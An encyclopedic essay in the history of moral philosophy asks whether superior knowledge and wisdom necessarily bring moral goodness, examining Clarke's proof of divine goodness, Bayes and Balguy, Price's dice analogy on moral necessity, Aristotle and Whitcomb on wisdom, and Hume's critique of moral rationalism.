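# Whether superior knowledge and wisdom necessarily bring moral goodness

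## What is being asked, and what knowledge, wisdom and goodness mean

Whether superior knowledge and wisdom necessarily bring moral goodness is a question in moral philosophy and the philosophy of religion. It concerns any superior mind, meaning one that far exceeds human beings in knowledge and reasoning. Such a mind could be infinite, as theologians suppose God to be, or finite, as an angel would be. In early eighteenth-century Britain, several philosophers believed they could prove by reason, without appeal to scripture, that the world has an eternal first cause of infinite knowledge. This raised the more precise question of whether such a proof, if it succeeded, would also show that the first cause is good, or whether its goodness would need a separate proof.

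Samuel Clarke (1675–1729), an English clergyman and associate of Isaac Newton, gave the best-known argument that goodness does follow from knowledge and wisdom. His *A Discourse Concerning the Being and Attributes of God*, which began as lectures at St Paul's Cathedral in 1704, set out to prove first that God exists and then, in "one clear and plain series of propositions", what God must be like. The eighth proposition covers intelligence, the eleventh infinite wisdom, and the twelfth and last goodness, justice and truth. Clarke derives these last three from the fitness of actions, his term for how well an action suits the persons and circumstances involved. He argues that an infinitely wise being must see this fitness.

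Thomas Bayes, the Presbyterian minister later famous for his theorem on probability, doubted that God's goodness could be proved from intelligence alone. His anonymous 1731 pamphlet, *Divine Benevolence*, restates the usual proof. An infinitely wise being knows what is fit to do and has no passions or temptations to draw it aside, so it does what is fit. It is always fit to make the innocent happy and always unfit to make them miserable, so God treats them kindly. Bayes would not call this proof fallacious, but he asked what reason makes giving happiness fit and reasonable in itself. He thought it beside the point that happiness is pleasant to creatures. If the reason is that giving happiness suits God's nature because God is benevolent, the proof assumes its conclusion. If it suits God's nature simply as an intelligent being, that needs to be proved, and Bayes could not find "any necessary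 connection between mere intelligence, though ever so great," and the approval of kind actions. He still believed that God was benevolent, and thought that the plentiful provision for happiness in the world showed it.

### Natural and moral attributes

Theologians traditionally divide God's perfections into two groups, natural and moral attributes. The natural attributes belong to God's constitution rather than God's will. *Divine Attributes*, an outline on the theological website Monergism, lists self-existence, eternity, omnipotence and omniscience among them. The moral attributes include goodness, justice and truthfulness. On Rehnman's reading, the American theologian Jonathan Edwards based the division on a difference between natural good and moral good.

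Monergism notes that some theologians count wisdom as a natural attribute in this scheme and others count it as a moral one. Binney and Steele, in a theological handbook, put it first among the moral attributes but describe it as "partly natural and partly moral", a compound of knowledge and benevolence. If they are right, infinite wisdom includes benevolence, and Clarke's eleventh proposition already includes much of his twelfth.

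According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Samuel Clarke* (2003), Clarke derived God's eternity, infinity and omnipresence from the idea of a necessary being, but needed further facts about the world to establish God's intelligence, will and moral perfections. He also held that God is omnipresent by a necessity of nature, but does what is best by a moral necessity, because of "the unalterable Rectitude of his Will". A moral necessity is the certainty that a free agent with given knowledge and motives will act in a certain way, though it has the power to act otherwise. So when Clarke says that an infinitely wise being must be good, he means a weaker kind of necessity than that of geometry.

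God's moral attributes mattered greatly to believers, who learned from them what treatment to expect. Bayes wrote that other perfections make God "awful and great", but only benevolence makes God an object of trust.

Bayes's pamphlet, *Divine Benevolence*, was a reply to *Divine Rectitude*, by the clergyman John Balguy, and the two titles name different ideas of goodness. Rectitude is a settled disposition to do what is right because it is right, and Balguy held that all God's moral perfections reduce to it. Benevolence is a desire for the happiness of others, and Bayes thought that God's rectitude, properly understood, reduces to that. The two can require different actions. Balguy supposed that God might also care about order and beauty in the universe, and that this might sometimes limit the happiness of creatures. A mind of perfect rectitude could then be perfectly good and still give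 those living under it reason to worry.

Bayes also complained that "rectitude" on its own is uninformative, because knowing that God does what is fit doesn't tell us what God will do unless we also know what makes an action fit. Aristotle had made much the same point in *Nicomachean Ethics* about the advice to follow the right rule. A patient whose doctor recommends whatever the medical art prescribes still doesn't know which medicine to take. Aristotle also observed that doing just acts unwillingly, or without knowing what one is doing, does not make a person just. On either idea of goodness, then, the question is about a mind's motives as well as its acts.

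### Reason and the moral sense

Moral rationalism is the view that reason alone can discover what is right and, in its strong form, move an agent to do it. Clarke and Balguy held this view. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, Clarke thought that the relation between one rational being and another who has done no wrong implies that it would be wrong for the first to kill the second. He held that denying this is as irrational as denying that three times three is nine, and he took the nearly universal agreement on both points as a sign that both are self-evident. If he was right, a mind that knows everything knows what is right. Whether it then does what is right depends on whether reason alone can also move it to act.

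Moral sense theory traces moral distinctions to feelings of approval and disapproval, and denies that reason alone could draw them. Francis Hutcheson (1694–1746) defined a sense as any tendency of the mind to receive ideas, and to feel pleasure or pain, independently of the will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson* describes the moral sense as the one by which people take pleasure in certain actions and love whoever does them, without thinking of their own advantage. Hutcheson compared such inner senses to a good ear for music, which is distinct from hearing, and wrote that the most accurate knowledge does not increase the pleasure beauty gives. If moral approval works the same way, adding knowledge to a mind that lacks the moral sense will never produce approval. David Hume, who followed Hutcheson here, concluded that beings with reason but no feelings, if any exist,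 could not tell virtue from vice.

Balguy objected that Hutcheson's theory makes virtue arbitrary, since God might have given people the opposite instincts. Hutcheson answered that a benevolent God would never have given people a liking for cruelty. This may be an adequate defence of human morals, but it assumes God's benevolence, so it cannot show whether that benevolence follows from God's knowledge.

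### How strong a claim

People who say that knowledge brings goodness may mean different things. The limit claim is that a mind with perfect knowledge would certainly be good. It implies nothing about minds that know less, and Clarke's argument needs only this claim. The proportional claim is that goodness rises with every increase in knowledge, so whichever of two minds knows more is also morally better. The tendency claim is that learning usually improves conduct.

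One counterexample is enough to refute the proportional claim. Suppose a clerk has kept honest books because it never occurred to him that anyone could falsify them. He takes an accounting course, learns how to do it, and begins to steal. He now knows more and behaves worse. We can't conclude anything from this about a mind that knows everything, because such a mind would also have whatever knowledge the clerk still lacks.

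The tendency claim can also be false while the claim about the limit is true. In an imaginary town of swindlers, the better educated swindle more, because education teaches them about contracts and other people's weaknesses. A complete grasp of what ruin is like for each victim would stop any of them, but no finite mind can have it. Learning therefore makes people in the town worse at every level anyone can observe, even though an omniscient swindler would stop.

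Knowledge could also tend to make people better without guaranteeing goodness. Schooling might improve most people because they already have sympathies it can develop, while a mind without sympathies could learn everything there is to know and remain indifferent. Evidence about how educated people behave therefore bears mostly on the tendency claim. A sound proof that an infinite mind must be good would not show that a finite mind must be good, even one far superior to ours.

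### Cleverness and wisdom

Much of the claim's appeal comes from the word "wisdom", which covers two abilities that Aristotle separated. Cleverness is the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set oneself. It deserves praise if the goal is noble, but is "mere smartness" if the goal is bad. This is nearly what philosophers now call instrumental rationality, skill at finding means to whatever ends one has. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, but it is sound judgement about what to do, including which ends are worth having. Aristotle says that a clever bad man may calculate correctly and get what he was after, and that what he gets will be a great evil.

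Aristotle argued that nobody can be practically wise without being good. In his view, all reasoning about action starts from a premise about what is best, which is the end to aim at. Only a good person gets this premise right, because wickedness distorts people's view of what is best. Someone who aims at the wrong end will choose the wrong action however skilfully they reason, so they lack practical wisdom. He also thought that practical wisdom differs from a craft in what deliberate mistakes show about a person. A pianist who plays a wrong note on purpose is a better pianist than one who can't help it, but a person who chooses badly on purpose is worse than one who does so by mistake.

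This gives the rationalists less support than they need. In Aristotle's account, virtue supplies the right aim and practical wisdom the right means, so good character must exist before practical wisdom can form. He also did not expect knowledge of the highest things to produce practical wisdom. He credited Anaxagoras and Thales with philosophic wisdom, a knowledge of things "remarkable, admirable, difficult, and divine", but reported the common opinion that they lacked practical wisdom because they did not know what was good for themselves. Young men, he observed, can be accomplished mathematicians but lack the experience that practical wisdom requires. He thought Socrates was wrong to treat the virtues as forms of knowledge.

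A rationalist can still infer from the argument that if vice deceives people about which ends are right, a mind that is never in error cannot be wicked. But this supports the rationalist only if facts and reasoning could correct the error in someone of bad character, and Aristotle holds that seeing the right end depends on virtue.

Whitcomb (2011), in *Wisdom*, rejects any link between wisdom and goodness. He holds that practical wisdom is knowing how to live well and theoretical wisdom is deep understanding, and that neither requires wanting to live well. He imagines a sage who takes a drug to cure a fatal illness and becomes so depressed that he no longer values or desires a good life. The sage still knows all he knew, and visitors who press him can still get good advice, so it would be odd to deny that he is wise. Whitcomb's second example is Mephistopheles, the devil to whom Faust sells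 his soul. Mephistopheles knows which advice will lead Faust to a bad life, so presumably he also knows which would lead him to a good one, and he is "wise but evil". In the legend, the devil was once an angel and fell because what he cared about changed. He lost no knowledge, so there seems to be no reason to think he lost his wisdom.

The inference about Faust is shaky, because ruining a life takes less knowledge than making one go well. Someone can know that arsenic kills without knowing much about diet. The fallen angel is the better case, and it shows where Whitcomb and Aristotle disagree. Whitcomb assumes that someone who turns bad can keep their knowledge of how to live, which Aristotle denies.

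Whitcomb still concedes that a person is unlikely to be both wise and wicked. He can think of no examples, in fiction or in life, apart from Mephistopheles and perhaps Machiavelli. He argues that someone who knows how to live well will probably do so, just as someone who knows how to walk well will rarely walk badly out of some strange desire. The comparison works for human beings, who mostly want to get somewhere when they walk, but it gives no reason to expect that a mind whose wants are unknown would live well if it knew how.

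Many psychologists, by contrast, include morality in their definition of wisdom. In 2020 Igor Grossmann and colleagues published a "common wisdom model" based on a survey of wisdom researchers and a 2019 meeting in Toronto. According to *Wisdom in the digital age*, they found that "the most common features" across definitions were moral aspirations and certain kinds of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. The metacognitive part includes balancing different viewpoints and knowing the limits of one's knowledge. The group kept both components in its later reply to commentators, *A Common Model is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom*. Ordinary usage also tends to link wisdom with morality. When researchers ask people to name someone wise, common answers include Gandhi, Jesus and Martin Luther King.

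*The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* describes an older definition that leaves out morality. The Berlin Wisdom Model defines wisdom as expert knowledge about the important and difficult issues of human life, together with an awareness that values differ and that life is uncertain. This definition doesn't exclude an evil character such as Mephistopheles. Even the moral definition may fit how people reason better than how they behave. In *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life*, Glück (2020) agrees that wisdom has a moral core. She says that after twenty years of studying wisdom she can produce answers that would probably score as wise, but admits that in family quarrels and useless meetings she sometimes yells and slams doors, or wants to.

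A survey of definitions is evidence about how researchers use a word. If wisdom includes good ends, then every wise mind is good by definition, but this doesn't explain how a mind comes to have such ends or whether it could acquire the rest of wisdom without them. The remaining dispute is whether knowledge and reasoning, described without reference to ends, bring good ends with them. A recent negative answer is Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it could ultimately want. Clarke counted moral truths among the things an infinite mind knows, so leaving them out of the description would decide the matter against him in advance. The mind in question therefore knows every truth, including any moral truths there are, and reasons without mistakes, with only its wants left unspecified.

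## Clarke's argument from infinite knowledge to infinite goodness

Clarke believed he could work out from such a mind's other perfections what it would want. The *Discourse*, which Jonathan Bennett put into modern English in 2013, was first published in 1705 as *A Demonstration of the Being and Attributes of God*, from lectures Clarke gave in 1704. In the introduction Clarke says he is writing for atheists who find the philosophical arguments against God stronger than the arguments for, rather than those who have never considered the question or are too attached to their vices to listen. For these readers he left scripture out and kept his reasoning as near to mathematics as the subject allowed. By the twelfth proposition he takes himself to have proved that there is one self-existent being, and that it is eternal, free, all-powerful and infinitely wise.

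Clarke complains that atheists who grant all of that still say they "can by no means see any necessary connexion" between these natural perfections and goodness or justice. He thought he could truthfully have said at once that goodness is as essential to God as eternity. But the atheists would have rejected the bare assertion, so he wrote *Proposition XII* as a "particular deduction" for them.

### The four premises

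Clarke runs the steps of his deduction together in a few very long sentences. It has four premises:

1. There are fitnesses and unfitnesses in the nature of things, prior to anyone's will.
2. An infinite mind cannot be ignorant of these fitnesses or deceived about them.
3. Knowledge of what is fit directs the actions of every intelligent being, unless something has corrupted its will.
4. A self-sufficient, all-powerful being has no want, fear or dependence that could corrupt its will.

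Clarke concludes that an infinite, self-sufficient and all-powerful mind always does what it knows to be fittest, and so acts with infinite goodness, justice and truth.

Clarke's case for premise 1 starts from the fact that different things exist. Their differences put them in different relations to one another, and these relations make some ways of treating them suitable and others unsuitable. Likewise, certain circumstances suit certain persons because of what those persons are like, before any lawgiver has commanded anything. Clarke's test case is that anyone who denies premise 1 must say it is just as fitting for an innocent being to suffer extreme and eternal misery as to be free of it. He also argues against the view that morality begins with human laws. Wise lawmakers choose a law because it promotes the good of mankind, and they would have had no reason to choose it over its opposite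 if nothing had been good or bad before there were laws.

The test case is powerful, but it shows only that people do not regard the two outcomes as equal. Hutcheson and Hume could accept this and explain it by people's feelings.

Premise 2 comes from the preceding proposition, on God's wisdom, which the Christian Classics Ethereal Library prints as *Proposition XI*. Clarke argues that a mind present everywhere knows everything that exists and, if it is also the source of every power that things have, everything those powers could produce. He concludes that it knows what would be "best and properest" in every possible case. This last step depends on premise 1. If fitness is a relation between things, a mind that knows all the relations knows what is fit. Otherwise, it could know every possible arrangement of the world without ranking any above the others.

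Premise 2 also assumes that the first cause has a mind. Clarke's main evidence for this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the world contains intelligent beings. He counted intelligence as a perfection and held that a cause must have at least as much of any perfection as its effect. His contemporaries called the whole proof "the argument a priori", but this step relies on experience.

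Clarke calls premise 3 "the true ground and foundation of all morality". In his view, intelligent beings ordinarily see what is fit and act on it, so only bad conduct needs explaining. He allows only ignorance, private interest or affection, and "some unreasonable and prevailing lust" as explanations. On this view, a man who knows he owes a debt and doesn't pay it must be moved by something else, such as greed or a fear of going short. Clarke doesn't argue for the premise, although a critic who thinks that knowledge alone moves nobody will deny it.

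Premise 4 removes the exceptions that premise 3 allows. Clarke traces all evil to "shortness of understanding, defect of power, or faultiness of will", and he thinks a faulty will itself results from some weakness or corruption. A being that needs nothing and depends on nothing has no wrong affections to sway it and no superior to compel it. The conclusion follows if weakness and need are the only sources of wrongdoing, which is open to dispute.

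Clarke therefore rests God's goodness on independence and power as well as knowledge. Infinite knowledge removes only the first of his three sources of evil. A courtier who knows every truth but whose life depends on a cruel king could see that it would be wrong to denounce an innocent man and still do it out of fear. Clarke's proof allows for this because the courtier lacks independence and power, which Clarke established for God in earlier propositions and did not derive from God's knowledge. So Clarke's conclusion is narrower than the limit claim, that any mind with perfect knowledge would certainly be good. He argues only that such a mind would be good if it also needed nothing and feared nobody.

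### Goodness, justice and truthfulness

A being that always does what is fittest might still be harsh if harshness were fit, so Clarke derives goodness, justice and truthfulness separately.

Clarke defines goodness as an unalterable disposition to give happiness to others, and he gives two arguments that God has it. The first is that God was already perfectly happy and so could not have created anything for gain. The only motive left is to share God's own perfections with creatures, as far as the nature of each allows. The second is that malice and envy are effects of want and weakness, so an all-sufficient being is free of them.

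The second argument excludes cruelty but not indifference, since a being might have neither malice towards its creatures nor any interest in them. The first argument has to rule out indifference, and it works only if God had some motive for creating. Clarke admits that nothing in God's nature required God to create anything or to keep it in existence afterwards. He says that God did so because it was "fit, and wise, and good". The argument therefore depends again on premise 1 and on the assumption that giving happiness is fit, and Bayes had asked for a reason to accept that assumption.

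Clarke's derivation of justice follows the four premises most closely. For him, justice means matching people's circumstances to what they are and deserve. Judges go wrong because they are deceived, biased, or afraid of someone powerful. God knows the rule of equity perfectly, has complete power to carry it out, and has no temptation to depart from it.

To show that God is truthful, Clarke lists the reasons anyone might have for saying something false or breaking a promise: rashness, forgetfulness, inconstancy, impotence, fear of evil and hope of gain. He holds that none of these can affect an infinitely wise and all-sufficient being. In a footnote he quotes Plato, who argued in the *Republic* that a god would have no reason to lie.

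The list leaves out lies told for someone else's benefit. A doctor who tells a terrified patient that the operation is minor may be neither afraid nor hoping to gain anything. A benevolent God could have the same kind of reason, so Clarke would have to show that such lies are unfit.

### Moral necessity

If God cannot fail to do right, it is hard to see why God deserves praise for it. Clarke took this problem seriously, partly because he was writing against Hobbes and Spinoza, who in his view left no room for freedom. He observed that people ask God to be gracious and thank God for mercy, but "no man prays to him to be omnipresent" or thanks him for knowing everything. They treat mercy as something God chooses. Clarke agreed, and held that goodness must be chosen to count as goodness. But he also wanted believers to rely on God's goodness as firmly as on God's eternity.

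Clarke used moral necessity to secure both. This necessity depends on a distinction between judging and willing, which *Was Clarke a Voluntarist?* (Wolf, 2022) reconstructs from several of his works. The understanding considers an action and judges it best. Clarke thinks this judgement is passive, because a mind can't help how things appear to it. The will is active and has the power to begin an action. The judgement gives the will a "moral motive", a reason to act, but does not push it as one moving ball pushes another. A perfectly wise being always acts on its best judgement, though nothing makes it do so. For God to choose otherwise would be, Clarke wrote, "a contradiction in terms, morally speaking", but "no contradiction in physicks".

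Leibniz thought that this left God's choices unexplained. If the will can follow a judgement or hold back under exactly the same conditions, he argued, nothing explains why it follows. Clarke replied that if the judgement did produce the choice, God would be passive and not an agent. This shows why he needed the distinction, but it doesn't explain what makes God's choices so certain. In *Proposition XII* he answers that "infinite knowledge, power, and goodness in conjunction" can act as steadily as fate. Since this answer already includes God's goodness, moral necessity cannot help to prove that God is good. It shows only how far we can rely on God's goodness once the four premises have established it.

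Scholars still disagree about how strong a necessity Clarke meant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Julia Jorati holds that moral necessity is as genuine as logical or physical necessity, though compatible with freedom. But Clarke says in one passage that the necessity by which God keeps a promise is "merely figurative and moral".

They also disagree about whether Clarke was an intellectualist or a voluntarist. An intellectualist believes that God wills things because they are good, while a voluntarist believes that they are good because God wills them. The historian John Henry counts Clarke as a voluntarist, partly because Clarke told Leibniz that the sufficient reason for a thing is often just "the mere will of God". Wolf answers that Clarke said this about choices between equally good options, such as where in empty space to put the world. Clarke thought that God always takes the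 better option when there is one, and he wrote that God wills what is right "because it was right". Wolf seems to be correct, since a voluntarist could not have asserted premise 1.

### Price's dice

Richard Price (1723–1791), a Welsh dissenting minister, defended much the same view of moral necessity with an example from probability, a subject he knew well. He edited Bayes's essay on chances after Bayes died. In *A Review of the Principal Questions in Morals* (1758; modernised by Bennett, 2008), Price separates moral impossibility from natural impossibility. It is impossible that a sane man with no motive to drink poison will drink it, and also impossible that he will drink it and survive. The first impossibility is moral and the second is natural, because he has the power to drink the poison but not to survive it.

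Price then turns to dice. His original text gives no particular numbers, and Bennett added the ones in the modern version. If a fair die has a million faces, the probability of throwing a face named in advance is one in a million, or 10^-6. The probability of throwing it twice in a row is 10^-12, and the probability of throwing it a million times in a row is 10^-6,000,000. Written as a decimal, that last number has 5,999,999 zeros between the decimal point and the 1.

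Nothing in the die prevents such a run, though most people would call it impossible and in practice nobody need ever worry about it. If the face can come up on the first throw, it can come up on every later throw. Price extends the example to a million dice, each thrown a million times and each showing the same face every time. The probability of that result over 10^12 throws is 10^-6,000,000,000,000, but it is still physically possible. Throwing a six with a blank die, by contrast, is impossible however many times one tries.

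Another difference between the two kinds of impossibility is that only one has degrees. It cannot be more or less impossible for two and two to make twenty, but a die is less likely to show a named face the more faces it has, and less likely to show it on every throw the more times it is thrown. Price places God's wrongdoing at the far end of this scale, comparing it to an infinite number of dice, each with infinitely many faces and thrown infinitely many times, all showing the same named face on every throw. This will certainly never happen, but God still has the power to create a miserable world or break a promise.

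Price needs the infinite dice because even a very small chance of wrongdoing would be too much for an eternal being. Suppose a mind had one chance in a million of doing wrong each time it acted, independently of its other actions. The chance that it would do wrong at least once in a million actions is 1 − (1 − 10^-6)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent, and this chance approaches certainty as the number of actions grows without limit. If the chance is the same for every action, it therefore has to be zero for the being never to do wrong. With infinitely many equally likely faces, any face named in advance has a probability of zero in modern terms, yet some face must come up. The example therefore shows, as Price wants, that something can be certain not to happen and still be within someone's power.

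The die comparison does not explain why God reliably avoids wrongdoing. A particular face is unlikely to come up because a fair die favours none of them, whereas God is supposed to avoid wrongdoing because God strongly favours what is right. Premises 3 and 4 have to explain that preference.

Price also argues that moral necessity takes nothing away from merit. The surer we are that someone will do what he believes to be right, whatever the obstacles, the more we admire him. Likewise, the worst man is the one we can always count on to do wrong when tempted. Price thinks that difficulty in doing right is a sign of weak virtue, so he rejects the view that human virtue must be greater than that of angels because it meets more opposition. A man who lifts a weight easily is no less strong than one who struggles with it. If Price is right, a God whom nothing could tempt would have the most merit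 of all.

He could say this because he recognised two sorts of freedom, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Price* (2019) describes. Physical liberty is the power to determine one's own actions. Moral liberty is the power to follow one's sense of right and wrong without other motives taking control. Someone who gives in to temptation has physical liberty but has failed to exercise moral liberty. God has both completely, so God's choices can be entirely predictable and still be entirely God's own.

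### From God to every mind

Clarke applied part of his argument to lesser beings. The reasons that always determine God's will, he wrote, "ought also constantly to determine" the wills of all other intelligent beings, and a creature that acts against them is trying to "make things be what they are not". He was cautious about whether these reasons actually do determine other wills. He thought that probably no created being is strictly incapable of sin, but that good angels and the saints in heaven will never in fact do wrong, because God has brought them close enough to see how attractive goodness is and has removed every temptation. Even for these superior minds, then, Clarke did not rely on knowledge alone. They are not self-sufficient, so God's protection has to take the place of self-sufficiency in premise 4.

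Price goes further in chapter 10 of the *Review*, holding that goodness, and not malice, is the disposition of every mind "in proportion to the degree of its knowledge and perfection", in Bennett's wording. He reasons that the differences and relations of things give rise to a rule of right, which reasonable beings respect and love to the extent that they know it. He concludes that God, who knows the rule best, follows it more closely than anyone else, by as much as God's understanding is higher.

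The second step makes premise 3 a matter of degree. Clarke held that knowledge of what is fit directs a being's actions unless something interferes, whereas Price held that the better a being knows what is right, the more strongly it is drawn to do it. Price's original *Review* states that an "inclination to rectitude cannot be separated from the view of it".

He also had a more direct argument that God is benevolent. People want their own happiness, he said, because of what happiness is like. That is a fact about happiness itself, so it is equally a reason to want other people to be happy. A mind that fully understood happiness would therefore want it for everyone. This assumes that it doesn't matter whose happiness it is. A selfish man could answer that he wants his own happiness because it is pleasant and because it is his, and that other people's happiness is pleasant but not his.

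Price's principle is a version of the proportional claim, and he can answer the apparent counterexample of the clerk who learns accounting and begins to steal. His argument concerns knowledge of the rule of right, and the clerk has learned only book-keeping. Even if the clerk had also come to see more clearly that stealing is wrong, his greed might have grown faster. Price knew that people often do what they believe to be wrong, and he thought that few of them were truly good. So his principle can mean at most that, other things being equal, a clearer view of what is right gives a stronger motive to do it, which doesn't guarantee that the more knowledgeable of two people will behave better.

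The word "perfection" causes a further difficulty. If a mind's perfection includes freedom from bad passions, Price's principle is nearly true by definition, since a mind without them that sees clearly what is right has little left to make it act wrongly. If perfection means only greater power of thought, the principle is bold, but premise 4 no longer supports it, because an angel or a human being has needs and can be afraid. Price would then have to show that as a mind's power of thought increases, its desire to do what it knows is right grows faster than all its other desires, and his argument gives no way of comparing the two.

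Even so, Price's principle covers far more than Clarke's proof, because it applies to any two minds when one understands more than the other. Clarke's proof applies only to a being with infinite knowledge, complete independence and unlimited power, and Clarke had already argued that there can be only one such being. People can compare finite minds and see how they behave, so Price's principle is open to evidence that could never count against Clarke's proof.

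## Whether reason alone can discover what is right

Clarke and Price both held that a mind which knows enough will know what is right. Clarke's proof depends on premise 1, that some actions are fit and others unfit whatever anyone wills, and premise 2, that an infinite mind cannot overlook or mistake these fitnesses. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (reprinted by Lumen Learning), Hume considered whether moral judgements, like judgements of truth, "should be the same to every rational intelligent being" or, like the perception of beauty, rest on "the particular fabric and constitution of the human species". If they rest on the human constitution, a superior mind with a different constitution might know every fact about an act of cruelty and not object to it.

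### Morals and geometry

Clarke supported premise 1 mainly by comparing morality with mathematics. He developed the comparison in a second course of lectures, published in 1706. The Christian Classics Ethereal Library prints the opening argument as *Proposition I*. He held that fitnesses arise from the relations between things, and that denying the plainest of them is like knowing geometry and denying that a square is double a triangle of the same base and height. Clarke thought that someone who has had the rule of right properly explained cannot help accepting it, just as someone who understands a geometrical proof cannot help accepting the proof. He thought this was true even of people who go on breaking the rule.

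He offered evidence that wicked people see the difference too. A robber would rather get the same money without murder, even if he were sure to escape punishment. People who profit from treachery still dislike the traitor. These observations are probably true of most people, but an ordinary feeling against bloodshed and betrayal would explain them as well as a perception of unfitness would.

Clarke also argued against Hobbes, who held that nothing is unjust until people make agreements. Hobbes admitted that it is reasonable for people to make agreements to avoid destroying one another. Clarke replied that destroying one another must then have been unreasonable before they agreed to anything. Hobbes can answer that each person wants to stay alive and that an agreement is a good way to do so. This makes the agreement fit for a purpose, but Clarke needs to show that an action can be fit in itself.

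Clarke's *Proposition I* considers the objection that nations disagree about right and wrong. It answers that two colours can shade into each other so gradually that no painter could say where one stops, and still be as different as red and blue. Clarke also thinks it doesn't matter if some nations know nothing of morality, since many know nothing of geometry. He says that a nation of rational and thoughtful people whose moral ideas were "universally and directly contrary" to his would be "a weighty objection". This is a fair test of what human beings believe, but because they all have human feelings, even complete agreement among them wouldn't show what a mind without those feelings would conclude.

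Hume traced the theory that morality rests on relations to Nicolas Malebranche, a French priest and philosopher, and named Ralph Cudworth and Clarke as later adherents. *Morality and Relations before Hume* (Duncan, 2025) examines how accurate this history is. In his 1684 treatise on ethics, Malebranche distinguishes relations of magnitude, which mathematicians study, from relations of perfection. He holds that a man is more perfect than a horse, and a horse more perfect than a stone, so a man deserves more esteem and love than a horse does. He also holds that human beings, angels and God all perceive the same relations of both kinds. This is a very strong form of premise 2, since it makes morality as common to all minds as arithmetic is.

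Malebranche recognized that someone might see clearly that minds are nobler than bodies without seeing that this obliges him to prefer them. He answered that God necessarily loves his own perfections, and therefore loves things more the more of those perfections they have, and that God made human beings in his own image. This explains the obligation by what God loves, so a critic could accept the whole ranking and still ask why a mind that didn't share God's love should care about it.

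Cudworth, a seventeenth-century Cambridge philosopher, fits Hume's history less well. Duncan finds it clear that Cudworth thought we know morality through reason, but much less clear that he thought morality consists in relations. Price took his view of the mind from Cudworth, who compared the world to a well-written book. A learned man perceives far more in it than an illiterate man or an animal does, although all three see the same marks. Cudworth concluded that the mind must supply ideas that the senses do not.

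Clarke names no single relation on which all of morality depends. Duncan finds several in his work. God's knowledge and eternity oblige us to admire God, while God's having created us obliges us to worship. But "God made us" does not by itself imply "we ought to worship God". The inference seems to need a further premise, that creatures ought to worship whoever made them, and each of Clarke's other relations would need its own. Clarke writes as though people simply see the fitness when they see the relation. The comparison with geometry is weak here, because a geometer can state the axioms that justify each step of a proof.

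He comes closest to a proof when he discusses equity. Whatever relation one man bears to another, the other would bear to him if they changed places. So if I judge it reasonable for you to do something for me, I must judge it reasonable for me to do the same for you in like circumstances. By this argument, a landlord who expects notice from his tenants but gives them none is inconsistent. But the argument begins with a judgement about what is reasonable, and we can't get that judgement from consistency alone, because a landlord who thinks that nobody owes anybody notice is also consistent.

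### Price on the understanding

Price tried to explain how the mind could simply see a fitness. Locke had taught that all ideas ultimately come from sensation or from the mind's notice of its own workings, so reason seemed able only to rearrange them. In chapter 1 of the *Review*, Price agrees with Hutcheson that the ideas of right and wrong are simple, meaning that they can't be broken into parts or defined except by synonyms. He also agrees that people approve of some actions without any further reason, since otherwise the reasons would never end. But he thinks Hutcheson was far too quick to conclude that such ideas must come from a sense.

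Price's alternative is that the understanding is itself a source of simple ideas. The eye can't judge sounds and the ear can't judge colours, yet people can tell that a sound and a colour are different, so the power that compares them cannot be a sense. He writes that sense "lies prostrate under its object". When someone sees that the two angles a line makes with another line equal two right angles, equality is a new idea, different from that of either angle. Price imagines a being confronted with one cubic inch of matter. With senses alone it would never get beyond what it saw and felt, but with an intellect it could go on to the ideas of possibility, space, number and cause, and from there to most of mathematics.

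He distinguishes this power from reasoning. Intuition, the immediate grasp of a necessary truth, can produce new ideas, but deduction cannot, because it works on ideas the mind already has. He complains that writers who deny that reason discovers morality usually have only deduction in mind.

This shows at most that right and wrong could be ideas of the understanding. To show that they are, Price asks readers to compare their idea of right with their ideas of a taste and of equality, and to notice which it resembles. He asks whether goodness and gratitude could appear to any mind "under the same characters, with cruelty, ingratitude, and treachery?" He knows that this evidence is limited, because people commonly mistake their own sensations for properties of objects, as he believes they do with colour. So he adds that a coloured body is, strictly speaking, as absurd as a square sound, while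 a right action is not absurd at all. That is true, but an idea can be free of absurdity and still match nothing real, as the idea of a haunted house can.

Price's last argument concerns superior minds. Every action has some nature, he says, and if no action is right or wrong in itself, then all actions are in themselves indifferent. God, whose understanding is perfect, would know this, so he could not approve or disapprove of anything and would be acting from blind inclination. This argument is too quick, because judging an action indifferent, meaning neither required nor forbidden, is itself a moral judgement. If Hume is right, reason alone makes no moral judgements, so a mind with only reason would not judge actions indifferent either.

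It is also unclear how far to trust intuition. Price was just as certain that the understanding discovers Newton's laws of motion without experience. Physicists now treat those laws as approximations that fail at very high speeds. A superior mind might suffer fewer such illusions, but that makes it harder for us to know which of our moral intuitions it would share. Price does establish that an idea can be simple without coming from a sense, and this affects how much Hume's argument can prove.

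### Hume's four relations

Hume made his case in 1740, eighteen years before Price's *Review*. His *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, which opens the third book of the *Treatise of Human Nature*, argues that reason cannot move the will and separately attacks the fitnesses themselves. This second argument starts from the premise that the understanding can only compare ideas or infer matters of fact. If reason alone discovers vice and virtue, they must therefore be either relations between ideas or matters of fact.

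He begins with relations, because his opponents said that morality could be demonstrated like geometry and everyone agreed that no matter of fact can be. Only four relations, in Hume's view, allow demonstration:

- **Resemblance**, as between two red cloths.
- **Contrariety**, as between a thing's existing and its not existing.
- **Degrees in quality**, as when one red is deeper than another.
- **Proportions in quantity or number**, as when one heap has twice as many stones as another.

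Each of these four relations holds between lifeless things as well as between people. If wrongness consisted of one or more of them, cloths and heaps of stones could be guilty. They can't be, so wrongness doesn't consist of these relations.

Hume remarks that nobody had advanced a single step in the promised demonstrations. This is a little unfair to Locke, who gave an example that Mattey sets out in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*. The idea of property includes a right to something, and injustice is the violation of that right, so where there is no property there is no injustice. The proof is sound if one accepts the definitions. But even a thief could follow it, and it does not establish whether people should respect property or have any at all.

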